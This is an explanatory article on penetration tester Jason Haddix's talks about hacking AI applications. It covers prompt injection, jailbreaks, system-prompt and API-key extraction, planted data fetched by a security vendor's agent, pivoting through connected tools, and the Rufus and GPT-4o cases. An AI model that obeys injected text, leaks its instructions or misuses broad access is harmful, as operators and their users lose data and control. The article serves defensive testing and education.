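# Jason Haddix on hacking AI applications: his talks and interviews since 2023

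## Who Haddix is and what he said about AI applications in 2023

Jason Haddix is an American penetration tester and trainer. Companies pay him to break into their systems, with permission, and report how he did it. Since 2023 he has spoken at conferences and on podcasts about attacks on AI applications, which are products that companies build around a large language model (LLM). An LLM learns from a very large amount of text and answers by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT is the best-known of these products, but Haddix talks mostly about those that ordinary businesses build for their customers and staff, such as help desks, search tools and assistants that look things up in the company's own files. Much of what he says comes from his own work, so it helps to know where he has worked and what he sells.

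Haddix told South in *Hackers Cracked AI Security*, a podcast interview from around December 2025, that he came to security through web hacking forums in the early 2000s and a city college course in ethical hacking. He worked for a consultancy that tested banks, then led penetration testing at HP, whose clients included Fortune 100 companies. Bugcrowd (2015) announced in May 2015 that he was joining as director of technical operations. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outside hackers for reporting flaws. He was then security chief of the video game company Ubisoft for three and a half years, and spent about a year at BuddoBot, a smaller firm that sells simulated attacks. He now runs his own company, Arcanum Information Security. He also has a role at the security company Flare, according to his speaker biography for the 2025 conference of OWASP, a software security foundation.

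Arcanum makes money from the problem Haddix describes. He told South that its income splits about evenly between consulting and training, that two of its six classes deal with AI, and that testing AI applications had been its biggest consulting service for a year. In *2 Day Training Attacking AI*, the listing for one of those classes, Haddix contrasted it with "academic AI red team content". He later drew a similar distinction between testing a model and testing a whole application. He therefore has a commercial interest in clients believing that the danger is high and sharing his view of what a proper test covers. His business also gives him access to systems that few outsiders see, and he publishes some of his teaching material for free. Little of this existed in the spring of 2023, when he was at BuddoBot and described AI as one of his interests and something businesses would ask about.

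### The parts of an AI application

An insurer might put an assistant on its website. A customer, the user, types a question into a chat window, which is one kind of interface. Another is an API, through which one program sends requests to another. The application combines the question with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which might tell the model to discuss only insurance. It may also fetch passages from the company's data, such as policy documents or the customer's record, and add them to the same text, a step engineers call retrieval. The model generates a continuation of the combined text, which the application shows to the customer. If the insurer has connected tools to the model, the output can also open a ticket, send a message or query a database. An LLM that takes actions through tools in this way is an agent.

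In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explained that an LLM makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Text from a stranger can therefore work as instructions, and prompt injection is when an attacker exploits this to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. The attacker may type them into the chat window or plant them in something the application will read later. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for a recruiter's AI system to approve it. A jailbreak, by comparison, gets a model to produce output that its maker trained it to refuse. Haddix used the two terms loosely in 2023 and said that the industry had not yet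 settled on a name.

### The first OWASP list for LLMs

His most detailed comments from that year are in *Safeguarding Against Malicious Use of Large Language Models*, an ITSPmagazine interview with host Sean Martin from about late May. They went through a draft list of ten risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose volunteers publish such lists for many kinds of software. OWASP (2023) had announced the LLM project on 23 May, saying that programmers and security researchers had no single, vetted resource to learn from.

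The draft was very new. Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at Contrast Security, produced version 0.1 alone over one weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Wilson described the process in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his later O'Reilly book. He recalled collecting research papers, having ChatGPT summarise them, showing it a few entries from OWASP's list for web applications and asking for an LLM list in the same format. The result was "primarily machine generated", and he did not mention this to the OWASP founder whose opinion he sought.

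ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* lists its ten items as prompt injection, data leakage, inadequate sandboxing (poor isolation of the machine that runs the model's code), unauthorised code execution, server-side request forgery (tricking a server into fetching something it should not), overreliance on LLM output, inadequate alignment with the intended use, insufficient access controls, improper error handling, and poisoned training data. Several of these come from web security. Haddix told Martin that the list was an alpha draft, that it mixed risks with vulnerabilities, that some items overlapped, and that nobody should use it as an audit checklist. By his count, more than a thousand people had already joined the project's Slack channel to argue about it.

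### Prompt injection as the way in

Haddix's main addition was to explain how the items relate to each other. He argued that prompt injection would be the "vehicle" for many of the others. An outsider who wants an application to run hostile code, or to fetch a file from inside the company's network, usually cannot reach the machine that would do it, but can type ordinary language into a chat window to get the model to make a request. A component behind the model then carries out the request with whatever access that component has. Haddix said that someone who controlled the machine behind an assistant could attack everybody using it, or could alter the system prompt and slowly change what the assistant told them.

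Haddix found this strange as well as worrying. He was used to breaking things with special characters, and now he had to use English. Using English also opened hacking to people with no background in it, and he mentioned a practice puzzle that someone outside the security industry had solved neatly.

In August 2026 OWASP again ranked prompt injection first, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported, but a ranking based only on recorded incidents would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but it is difficult to test because it treats a lack of cases as a sign of effort. Haddix's description of injection as the "vehicle" suggests another possible explanation, which is that an incident that begins with injection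 and ends with stolen records could well be recorded as a leak. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second in the 2026 list, and practitioners' opinion of that risk closely matches the incident record. Neither explanation shows that injection lies behind most real attacks, which remains a judgement by people who work in the field.

### Data theft and the comparison with SQL injection

Haddix said he would want the same things from an AI application that he used to want from SQL injection: usernames and passwords, private information, and credit card details. SQL injection, the best-known flaw in web security, affects websites that insert what a visitor types, such as a name, directly into a database query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language used for these queries, the database runs it as a command. An attacker can use this to read the entire database through a search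 box. When Martin imagined a shopping assistant on the marketplace Etsy, Haddix answered that an attacker might try to extract what sellers earn or where they live.

David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous. Parameterised queries properly fix SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command. An LLM has no such separation. David C prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that a less privileged outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. He says that many security professionals with a web background misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it is conceptually similar to SQL injection.

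The objection applies only partly to Haddix. He was comparing what attackers could steal, and he was right that both attacks can use a public input box to reach private records. He did not say that the same kind of fix would work for both, and in the same interview he said that no great solution existed. Still, his listeners were the people David C has in mind. A web tester who hears "like SQL injection" may well expect someone to find an equivalent of the parameterised query eventually, and the comparison gives no reason to doubt that.

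### Connected tools and training data

Haddix expected the risk to grow with each system a company connected to its LLM. He said businesses saw a way to make money from the data they had collected. They would put an LLM on top of it, then link the LLM to internal tools such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, and Salesforce, which holds customer records, because an assistant needs live information to be useful. Each link would also give an outsider a way in. His example was an attacker who uses a company's public assistant to send a Slack message to someone inside the company. He presented this as a case of the old security rule that complexity brings vulnerabilities. He also expected access rights to be a weak point. A company would intend its assistant to do one or two things but fail to restrict the systems behind it, so a user could trick the assistant into giving access to much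 more.

At this stage, though, he worried most about the data that companies would train their models on. He told Martin to expect somebody to find a creative way to extract any private records a model had learned from. When an application retrieves a document from a store to answer a question, the company can check whether that user may see it, but it can't make that check once a model has absorbed the document in training, and the model answers everybody. Haddix did not distinguish between retrieval and training in 2023. Within a single answer he described an LLM pulling information from a company's internal stores and called the same information training data. The systems he described to South in late 2025 mostly used retrieval, with models connected to ticket systems, wikis and customer records.

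The concern about training was common at the time. In the ReversingLabs article, the company's Matt Rose warned that whatever employees typed into ChatGPT would become training data and could surface in answers about their organisations. Haddix extended the concern to public data. He said people had already got ChatGPT to reveal personal details in some cases, and he thought that models able to read images would soon answer questions such as where a person walks the dog, using only public photographs.

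Haddix trusted none of the existing protections. Vendors trained their models to refuse, wrote long system prompts, and were starting to experiment with guardrails, which are filters on a model's input or output. Some guardrails are themselves AI models. He said "There aren't great solutions", but limited that judgment to "right now". His opinion of guardrails had barely improved by the end of 2025.

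### What he had to go on

Most of this was a forecast, and Haddix used the future tense for what companies and attackers would do. He described no client's system and no breach at a company that had deployed an LLM. One of his two kinds of evidence was practice games, including Gandalf, from the security company Lakera, in which the player tries to talk a wizard into revealing a password over seven levels. Such games prove that a model told to keep a secret can be led to reveal it, but they are little evidence of how often businesses give a model access to secrets.

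The other kind was early probing of ChatGPT's code interpreter, a feature that runs programs inside a sandbox, an isolated computer. Haddix said that he and others had extracted basic information about that machine, but that nobody, to his knowledge, had broken out of it. He credited OpenAI with isolating it really well and predicted that other vendors would do it badly. This was the only real product he discussed at any length, and its main barrier had held. That does not refute his argument, which was about companies with fewer resources than OpenAI, but in May 2023 he was arguing from how software usually goes wrong.

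He also predicted that "in a couple years" there would be thousands, maybe hundreds of thousands, of APIs with LLMs behind them, and that practically any API would take natural language. He shared this view with Daniel Miessler, a friend and former HP colleague who had just published a map of the places where AI applications could be attacked. Direct counts of such APIs are hard to find, but OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real-world AI security incidents for its latest list. Several incidents can hit one product, and the figure comes about a year after his deadline, but that many incidents do imply a large number of systems in use. The lower end of his range therefore looks correct, and the upper end may be right too. The incident count falls well short of supporting his claim about practically every API.

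### The AI Village challenge

In June 2023, Haddix appeared on Tanya Janca's podcast We Hack Purple and made largely the same argument he had made to Martin, with more emphasis on how easily models do bad things. He talked about attacking AI systems in plain language instead of code, cleaning up data, and what a red teaming exercise on such a system looks like. He ended both conversations by pointing people to the AI Village, a group within the DEF CON hacking conference. He was a member of the group, which was preparing a public contest for August.

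Cattell, Carson and Chowdhury, in *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, listed Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability as the companies supplying models for the contest, and said that observers were coming from the White House and the European Union, among others. Kasten, who took part, put attendance at about 2,450 people, each with 50 minutes to earn points by making eight models misbehave. Kasten also reported the organisers' estimate that the contest doubled the number of people who had ever red-teamed an AI model. Some of the models had deliberately weakened defences, so a high success rate in the contest would not carry over to products on sale.

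It was also the first real test, at any scale, of part of what Haddix had been saying. He had told Martin that participants would try to draw out bias, racism, sexism and help with weapons, all of which he placed under alignment, the seventh item of Wilson's draft. The companies had supplied models to attack, whereas most of his interview was about customer records, Slack connections and badly set permissions, which belong to the applications that businesses build around a model. Cattell and colleagues also noted in their announcement that AI "only forms a part of a product".

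## The argument for testing the whole application, not only the model

Haddix's main argument is that most AI red teamers try to make a model produce output it should not, while a company's worst losses come from what the application around the model can reach. By 2025 he had a method for testing AI applications and a talk about it, "Attacking AI", which he gave as a keynote at the Bug Bounty Village of DEF CON 33 that August. He taught the same material in a two-day class at OWASP's conference in November. In 2026 he gave versions of the talk at the security conferences NDC Security and BSides Seattle, and in a February webcast for the organisers of the RSA Conference.

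### Why he treats the model as one target among several

Haddix calls the first kind of work AI red teaming and the second AI penetration testing. A red teamer might get the insurer's website assistant to insult a customer or explain how to make something dangerous, which would embarrass the insurer but wouldn't lose anyone's records. A penetration tester might get the same assistant to show one customer another customer's claim, or to send staff a message that seems to come from a colleague. Both could use the same trick on the model, but the damage depends on what the insurer has connected to it.

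The argument is strongest for companies that rent their models. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, makes the same case from his work at the security company SpecterOps, where he leads more than 50 consultants. Most organisations, he says, build applications around somebody else's model, and he mostly finds old mistakes in new products. An insurer, for example, can do little about a jailbreak in its rented model except wait for the supplier to fix it, but if the assistant's account can read every claim on file, the insurer can restrict that account itself.

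Van Tuyl's example is the attack on Salesloft's Drift chatbot. The attackers broke into one environment, took credentials, and stole the digital keys that gave the chatbot access to other companies' systems. They used no trick specific to AI, and testing the chatbot with hostile prompts would not have exposed the weakness. SpecterOps sells services for tracing this kind of access, so Van Tuyl has much the same commercial interest as Haddix, but the Drift case supports both their arguments.

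*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds a reason to expect security testers to be useful here. It contrasts AI red teaming, which is recent, with the older practice of red teaming in computer security, where teams start from a realistic picture of the attacker and look for the flaws that carry the highest risk. Haddix's method starts in a similar way.

### The method, stage by stage

Sources differ on the number of stages. Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)*, a summary of a 2025 video that Haddix made with the YouTube channel NetworkChuck, lists six. The OWASP (2025) listing for his November class has seven. The video summary combines the system prompt with the data, and the application with onward movement. Counted separately, the stages come to seven, so the sources probably group them differently.

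A tester begins by finding every route by which text can reach the model. The chat window is the obvious one, but Haddix also looks at APIs and internal apps. Text can also arrive in a document or support ticket that the application reads later. Someone who tests only the chat window will miss these other routes, and an attacker needs only one of them.

The next stage covers the surrounding systems, which Haddix calls the ecosystem. The abstract for his webcast, RSAC's *Attacking AI* (2026), lists agents, automations, plugins, the tools developers use to build and run software, and components from outside suppliers. In AI Security Podcast's *The Future of AI Security is Scaffolding, Agents & The Browser* (2025), he and Daniel Miessler discussed one reason for this stage, which is that an attacker can use the LLM to deliver attacks on a company's own developers and connected applications.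 The assistant passes the attack on and the harm happens later in another program, so a tester who looked only at the assistant's answers might see nothing wrong.

In the third stage, Haddix does conventional red teaming on the model itself. He told South that he belongs to BT6, a group that tries to jailbreak a model within 24 hours, though he said other members do most of the hard work. He takes part in this work himself, but he described jailbreaking and red teaming as a subset of the field.

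The tester then tries to extract or override the system prompt. The prompt shows what the application is supposed to refuse and which tools it has, and careless developers sometimes leave passwords or keys in it. It can also explain odd behaviour. Haddix said in the NetworkChuck video that he had persuaded GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reveal a system prompt in which OpenAI told it to match the user's emotional tone. Soon afterwards, people began complaining publicly that the model was too agreeable.

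At the data stage, testers check whether a user can make the application retrieve someone else's data, which would be theft. They also check whether an outsider can plant a document that the application will retrieve and trust, which would let the outsider influence what the assistant tells other people.

The sixth stage covers the application as ordinary software, including its login, its checks on user input, and its handling of the model's output. A website that displays this output without checking it may run hostile code in a customer's browser. Web testers have looked for flaws like this for two decades, and the LLM only gives attackers another way to reach them.

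The last step is pivoting, in which the tester checks whether control of the assistant gives access to other systems. This depends largely on least privilege. If a sales assistant can only read the record of the customer it is serving, an attacker who controls it gains little. Companies often give such tools far wider access because it is quicker. Haddix wrote in *Post Hacker Summer Camp Issue Pt 1*, an issue of his newsletter Executive Offense, that he had used prompt injection to get into a healthcare company's internal systems.

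Haddix's company publishes a classification of prompt injections for the parts of the test that involve persuading a model. It sorts them by intent (what the attacker wants), technique (how the text manipulates the model) and evasion (how the attack gets past filters). *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1* describes the July 2026 version, which also covers the inputs where attacks enter and has 172 entries, up from 107. Testers can use the classification as a checklist and a shared vocabulary for their reports, but it doesn't include success rates. Haddix mentioned 9.9 trillion possible combinations in the video, but that figure only counts the ways someone could combine the parts.

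### What had changed since 2023

Most of the targets were familiar from 2023, when Haddix warned about assistants linked to Slack and Salesforce. At that time he discussed biased answers, weapons advice and stolen customer records as items on a single OWASP list, but by 2025 he had divided them between two kinds of test.

He had also shifted his attention from training data to retrieval and agents. Agents increased the risk because a model that has memorized private records can only leak them, while an agent with tools can also change things.

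He also now had tests to report on. Conference Intel's *Attacking AI*, a summary of the BSides Seattle keynote, mentions three years of AI penetration tests on production systems. That figure is probably a little high. daily.dev's *Attacking AI*, on the NDC Security talk, gives more than two years, and the OWASP class drew on assessments from 2024 and 2025. In mid-2023 he had not yet described any client's system. Still, even two years of such work gave him a much better basis than he had for his forecasts.

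An AI-written review on Conference Intel called the DEF CON keynote "solid craft, not groundbreaking research", because others had already documented the individual findings. This is hardly a fault in a testing method, because clients should have more confidence in a weakness that several testers have found separately.

### The case for testing output in its own right

Some of the disagreement is about what "AI red teaming" means. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* defines it broadly enough to include bias, misinformation, data leaks and the security of supporting infrastructure such as APIs. By that definition, red teaming already covers much of what Haddix says it leaves out. Van Tuyl uses the term for tests of the full system. Haddix himself gave a version of his talk in February 2026 subtitled "Practical AI Red Team Techniques",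 according to *The Autonomous Offense Era*, another issue of his newsletter. A company buying an AI red team test therefore has to ask what the testers will attack.

A more serious objection is that the output itself can be the harm. A recruitment tool might rank applicants by ethnicity, or a medical assistant might recommend a dangerous dose, even if nobody has broken in and every permission is correct. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some used in employment and education, to resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs. Companies that make models have another reason to test output, since a weakness in a model can affect every product built on it.

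Haddix's third stage leaves room for such tests, but his argument makes them a low priority. That makes sense for the help desks and sales assistants he mostly talks about, but much less for the recruitment tool. Van Tuyl accepts that model testing "matters". HackerOne's *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach* recommends both a dedicated penetration test and AI red teaming once AI becomes central to a product or touches sensitive data. HackerOne sells security testing, so it has an obvious reason to recommend both, but using both is useful because checking permissions would not find the biased ranking and checking answers could easily miss the overpowered account. A company with a rented model, a small budget and a lot of connected data should probably check the account's permissions first.

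### When the same attack gives different results

In *DEF CON 33*, HackerOne researcher Bozdemir wrote that the discussion at that conference had moved from defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable and tying it to real risks. Repeatability is difficult, though. A penetration tester normally reports a flaw with the steps that reproduce it, and the client repeats those steps after fixing the flaw to make sure they no longer work. But an LLM usually chooses its words with some randomness, so an attack that fails now may work in a minute.

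Hussein Bahmad, who manages penetration testers at NVISO, argues that the usual testing routine doesn't work for AI applications. Traditional tests assume that a given input has a definable correct output and that the system behaves the same way each time. He describes a team that tested its chatbot against known jailbreaks and found no problems. Two days after launch, a user got the chatbot to reveal its instructions with a variation the team had never tried.

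If an attack works on average once in fifty independent tries, a tester who makes ten attempts has about an 82 percent chance of seeing all of them fail, while an attacker who makes 200 has about a 98 percent chance of at least one success. For the same reason, ten failed attempts in a retest are weak evidence that a fix worked.

Van Tuyl's answer is to log every input and output, repeat each attack several times and record the conditions in which it succeeds. This takes longer, but clients do accept such findings. NVISO cites HackerOne figures showing that valid prompt injection reports to bug bounty platforms rose 540 percent in 2025, but without the starting number, the increase does not show how common such reports are.

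The objection affects some of Haddix's stages much more than others. Bahmad agrees that traditional testing still works for logins, input checks, output filters and limits on how often a user can send requests. It also works for permissions. The assistant's account either can or can't delete a customer's record, and a tester can find out which without persuading the model of anything. Results are least certain at the model and system prompt stages. There, a tester can reasonably assume that some injection will eventually succeed and spend the time finding out what it would lead to, which is close to what Haddix already recommends.

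### How much of the testing AI can do

Software can repeat an attack hundreds of times, and Haddix has gradually given AI a larger part in testing. In January 2024, on The Phillip Wylie Show's *Jason Haddix*, he compared it to "a colleague next to you" who would answer basic questions about unfamiliar technology. In the 2025 video he said that AI was good at finding common flaws but lacked the inventiveness of experienced bug hunters. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) offers a likely explanation for AI's success with common flaws. Practitioners can apply what they learn on practice systems to real ones, which suggests that much of the job is matching patterns, and LLMs are good at that.

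Around the turn of 2026, Haddix told South that most of his company's tests were manual and that AI helped with "like 20% or 30%". He did not say whether this meant hours, tasks or findings, so the figure is best read as an impression. He compared AI to earlier tools such as Burp Suite, which web testers use to inspect and alter traffic, and said AI would probably take over more of the work. His example was a bot, built in about two days during a class, that searches a website's JavaScript for weaknesses.

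Haddix was more enthusiastic in his February 2026 newsletter, where he announced that the era of autonomous testing had arrived. He praised XBOW, a company that builds AI hacking agents, for a system that reasoned as a person would to find access flaws, which let a user see somebody else's record by changing an identifier in a request. He still left unusual cases to human intuition. In the same issue, he reported that curl, a widely used data transfer tool, was closing its bug bounty because of worthless AI-generated reports. He was also taking orders for a course on building hacking bots.

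By May he was more careful. In *Security in a post-Mythos world*, written after a public conversation with XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, he argued that AI had solved a problem of scale, not skill, since there had never been enough people to read all the code in a browser like Firefox. He thought AI was strong on source code and weaker on live systems, especially when it had to know what the business intended. One agent had reported a "critical" access flaw in a client's application, but the client had deliberately made that data public. In February he had praised XBOW for finding this kind of flaw. The two accounts are compatible, because an agent can reason well about access and still not know which records are private. He also warned that many of the bugs in AI companies' announcements were impossible to exploit or in poorly defended software.

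Chrome is well defended, but in August 2026 Dolan-Gavitt and XBOW's agents combined three previously unknown bugs into an attack that ran code on a Windows computer when the user opened a web page, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported in October. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. The work took six days and cost about $40,000 in AI charges. Google fixed the bugs and paid its top reward of $250,000. Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before LLMs a team of four would have needed six to nine months. But the six days followed months of preparation, including an earlier Chrome attack that took two months.

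The agents searched the source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the attack, but the researchers still picked targets, supplied context, challenged the results and decided which pieces to combine. This fits Haddix's view that AI is strongest on source code and needs an expert working with it. The attack is also a strong counterexample to his suspicion that AI mostly finds minor bugs. His figure of 20 to 30 percent is probably out of date for work on source code. It may hold up better for tests of a client's live assistant, where somebody has to find out which records the company means to keep private.

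Criminals appear to have been slower to change. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (September 2026) argued that most attackers had not yet adopted generative AI, that LLMs are far slower than ordinary code, and that security vendors exaggerate the threat to profit from it. Google Cloud had reported in the spring that some attackers, including less skilled newcomers, were already using AI, which is consistent with most attackers not using it. TrustedSec's *AI Offense is Not Noclip Mode* predicts that AI's main advantage will be persistence, because it can keep trying variations on known attacks long after a human tester's budget has run out. Applications built on LLMs are especially exposed to this, because an attack that has failed forty times may still work on the next attempt.

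## What he reports finding in clients' systems

Since August 2025 Haddix has described several tests of clients' AI applications, without naming the clients. At DEF CON 33 he spoke about a healthcare company and about a second company where leaked keys let him into two business systems. In December he told South about a security company whose agent had taken in planted data. His 2026 talk at NDC Security covered a healthcare company, a company in the car industry and a vendor of security monitoring software. The two healthcare companies may be the same one, and so may the two security companies, but the sources don't make this clear. Depending on how many of his accounts overlap, he has described about five to nine clients.

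### A chat feature that showed everyone's conversations

One client had added a chat feature to a web application with many users. The application streamed chat logs to users' browsers over a live connection without separating them by user. Haddix told South that anyone who inspected the data arriving in their browser could read everyone else's conversations.

A chat service between people could fail in the same way, so this was an ordinary web flaw in an AI product. But Haddix also told South that people treat these assistants as a "work buddy" and tell them personal things, which may have made the leak more harmful.

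Others have reported comparable mistakes. In July 2025, Krebs on Security (2025) reported that researchers had used an old test account at Paradox.ai, which makes an AI hiring bot, to reach a system that held all the chats for one of its clients. Paradox.ai confirmed this, said the researchers had downloaded only five chats containing candidates' information, and admitted that it should have closed the account, unused since 2019. The security consultancy SRLabs found a large organisation's public assistant running with a debugging mode switched on. This gave access to administrator credentials and, through them, to the identity tokens the assistant held, without anyone attacking the model.

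### Keys and permissions that opened too much

In the August 2025 video with NetworkChuck, Haddix described a sales assistant that a client's staff used through Slack and that collected customer data from several sources. According to Video Highlight, its permissions were too broad and nothing checked the input to its API calls. Coconote's *AI Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), another summary of the video, adds that such weaknesses let attackers write notes and trigger further attacks. For example, a note in a customer's record could carry an attack to the next employee who opened it.

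The client was also sending confidential Salesforce data to OpenAI, because its engineers and its security team had not talked to each other. Haddix told South that whether using an outside supplier is a mistake depends on how much risk a company accepts, and that many companies already trust Microsoft with similar data. At this client, the people who should have made that decision apparently did not know it was needed.

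He gave South a similar example, in which an agent drew on Salesforce, support tickets, wiki pages and an inventory of the company's equipment, and all of that data went to OpenAI. He described it as a typical exchange with a client, so it could be the same case or a blend of several.

The leaked keys were API keys, which work like passwords between programs. Haddix wrote in Executive Offense that he had extracted them from a client's application and gained access to Jira, where companies track tasks and support tickets, and to Salesforce. He probably found them in the system prompt, since Conference Intel's review of the same talk mentions case studies with keys written there. At NDC Security, according to daily.dev, he also described extracting system prompts and API keys from AI systems in the healthcare and car industries. Keys in a system prompt aren't safe, because models are poor at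 keeping the prompt private.

Haddix did not say in his newsletter which of the healthcare company's internal systems he reached through prompt injection, or whether they held patients' records, so it is hard to judge how serious the breach could have been. The model must have had access to those systems or been able to reveal a way into them.

### Planted data in a security product

The security company's product gave analysts background on the alerts they were investigating. Its LLM was custom-trained, and its agent could search the internet for information about attackers and their campaigns. Haddix told South that his team used prompt injection to make the agent fetch data it had prepared and bring that data into the system. Analysts use this background to decide which alerts matter, so false entries could lead them to dismiss a real attack or blame the wrong group.

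The company had not considered this possibility, and Haddix said the attack was not complicated. A conventional program can also store a false report, but it normally collects reports only from sources its programmers chose. The testers could get this agent to use a source of their own.

### Rufus and GPT-4o

Haddix has also talked about two products he could name. One is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, whose guardrails failed to recognise a forbidden request when it was disguised. 0Din, a programme Mozilla founded to reward people who find flaws in AI models, published the finding in February 2025 in *Amazon Rufus Guardrail Jailbreak*. It rated the flaw a "significant risk", a level that includes instructions for making recreational drugs. Both 0Din and Mozilla's *The 0Din Discovery That Strengthened Amazon's AI Shopping* credit 0Din's own researchers and do not mention Haddix. He may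 have contributed to the finding, or he may have been presenting it after it was published.

Amazon updated its filters, according to Mozilla. But *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026) reported that people could still get Rufus to answer questions unrelated to shopping. This failure is much milder, but it suggests that Amazon had not made Rufus hard to manipulate in general.

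The other product is GPT-4o, whose system prompt Haddix said he extracted shortly before the public complaints about its flattery. Other evidence supports what he said the prompt contained, but not when he obtained it. On 29 April 2025, Willison (2025) published a comparison of the old and new prompts, and the old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone. Willison's copy is not fully independent evidence, because it came from the jailbreaker known as Pliny, who leads Haddix's group, BT6. Willison also quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the original system message had unintended effects on the model's behaviour, which is better confirmation. OpenAI had reversed the update by 1 May, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (2025).

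Both findings concern the model and its filters, and neither gave access to customer records. They fit his view that the worst losses come from the systems around the model, though he chose the examples himself.

### How many of the cases depend on the LLM

If Haddix's stories come from five clients, the LLM was a way in at four of them: the healthcare company, the company with the leaked keys, the security vendor and, at least potentially, the company with the sales assistant. The fifth client's chat feature would have been just as vulnerable without an LLM. The four cases support his 2023 description of prompt injection as the "vehicle" for other attacks.

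The share is much smaller if we count only cases where the LLM caused the damage. An exposed key is dangerous however an attacker finds it, and any hijacked program with the sales assistant's permissions could have done similar harm. The healthcare case probably belongs with these two, although too few details are public to be sure. That leaves the security vendor, where the main problem was that the agent followed the testers' instructions. By this stricter test, about one case in five depends on the LLM. Five selected stories can't give a reliable percentage, but they show how easily people could disagree about whether AI was to blame in the same cases.

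Other testers describe a similar mixture. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* says that prompt injection, otherwise a lower risk, becomes potentially serious when an attacker chains it with another flaw. Quarkslab did this in a client test, combining LLM and web flaws to get from an ordinary account to an administrator's. NCC Group's *Live from RSAC* (2026) lists misconfigured agents, excessive permissions and weak data provenance (not knowing where data came from) among the problems security teams face. Two of the three closely match Haddix's cases.

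SRLabs puts more weight on conventional flaws and says the most severe weaknesses in AI assistants often have nothing to do with prompt injection. The difference may partly reflect what each tester looks for. Haddix teaches prompt injection, so he is likely to find it often and to choose it for his talks. SRLabs was making the opposite point and chose a case that supported it.

### Whether haste explains the failures

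Haddix blames the fear of missing out. He told South that companies see competitors adopting AI and rush to do the same, without a security design review or specialists to advise them. The sales assistant is a good example, since a conversation between two teams would at least have raised the question of OpenAI. The chat feature is another, since a routine web test would probably have caught the leak.

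This explanation fits the security vendor less well. The vendor had thought about threats, but not about the attack Haddix's team used. A review by the same people would probably have missed it too, so the vendor seems to have lacked knowledge more than time. Haddix also told South about clients at the other extreme, which had filters in front of their models and development teams that understood AI. His team still took control of the agents on some of the more advanced systems, but needed more elaborate injections to do it.

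HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) describes a documentation assistant for doctors whose seller marketed it as secure and fully compliant. The researchers took two hours to find an attack that combined hidden instructions with a badly flawed service for producing PDFs. HiddenLayer sells AI security and did not name the product, so the case has some of the same weaknesses as Haddix's. But if the account is accurate, certification did not prevent a serious failure. The forgotten account at Paradox.ai doesn't fit the explanation well either, because it dated from 2019 or earlier, before the rush to adopt LLMs.

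Haddix cannot show that haste causes these failures, because he has no comparison group of companies that moved slowly. His clients had paid for a test, so they were not ignoring security entirely, though some may have called him only after the product was running. Haste convincingly explains the broad permissions and the leaking chat feature, but it is a weaker explanation for the prompt injections, which also worked against companies that had taken some care.

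### How far to trust the accounts

Outsiders can't check most of these stories. Clients rarely let testers name them, so the anonymity is normal, but it means no client has publicly confirmed a finding or disputed its seriousness. Haddix has not said how many systems he tested or how many had serious flaws, so readers can't tell whether such flaws are common across the industry or limited to a few companies. He also picks cases that will interest an audience, and alarming stories help to sell his tests and classes.

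Haddix's accounts are specific and fairly consistent, which counts in his favour. The Video Highlight and Coconote summaries agree, but this only confirms what he said in the video. He described the same kinds of connections and oversights to South about four months later, which is more useful evidence. He also told South that "some of the bugs are so dumb", which makes him look less skilled, though it is also a good reason to hire a tester.

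Documented incidents are another way to judge whether his cases are plausible. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron got into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. A flaw in an image-processing library first let them run code on the server of OpenAI's public help forum. A second flaw, in OpenAI's sign-on system, let them move from the forum into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who logged in there. At least one employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the code, which proved that they had access. People also connect these accounts to Slack and email, so an attacker could have reached much more.

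The hackers used no prompt injection, but they did use Anthropic's Claude models to help develop the attack. Collins (2026), in *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours*, reports that they struggled until a newer version came out. The case strongly supports Haddix's advice to test everything around the model, because a flaw in a help forum led to private source code through a connected AI account. It supports his emphasis on prompt injection less strongly. Haste also explains little of the case, since the image flaw was there because a Linux distribution had been slow to carry over an existing security fix.

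OpenAI confirmed it had fixed its part about 14 hours after the first report, and later paid $6,500. It said its bug bounty rules excluded the forum, which another company hosted, and that the payment covered only the flaw on its own side. Discourse, the company behind the forum software, published a security advisory. Hacktron has a commercial interest in the story too, but two affected companies acknowledged the flaws. None of Haddix's client cases has been confirmed in this way.

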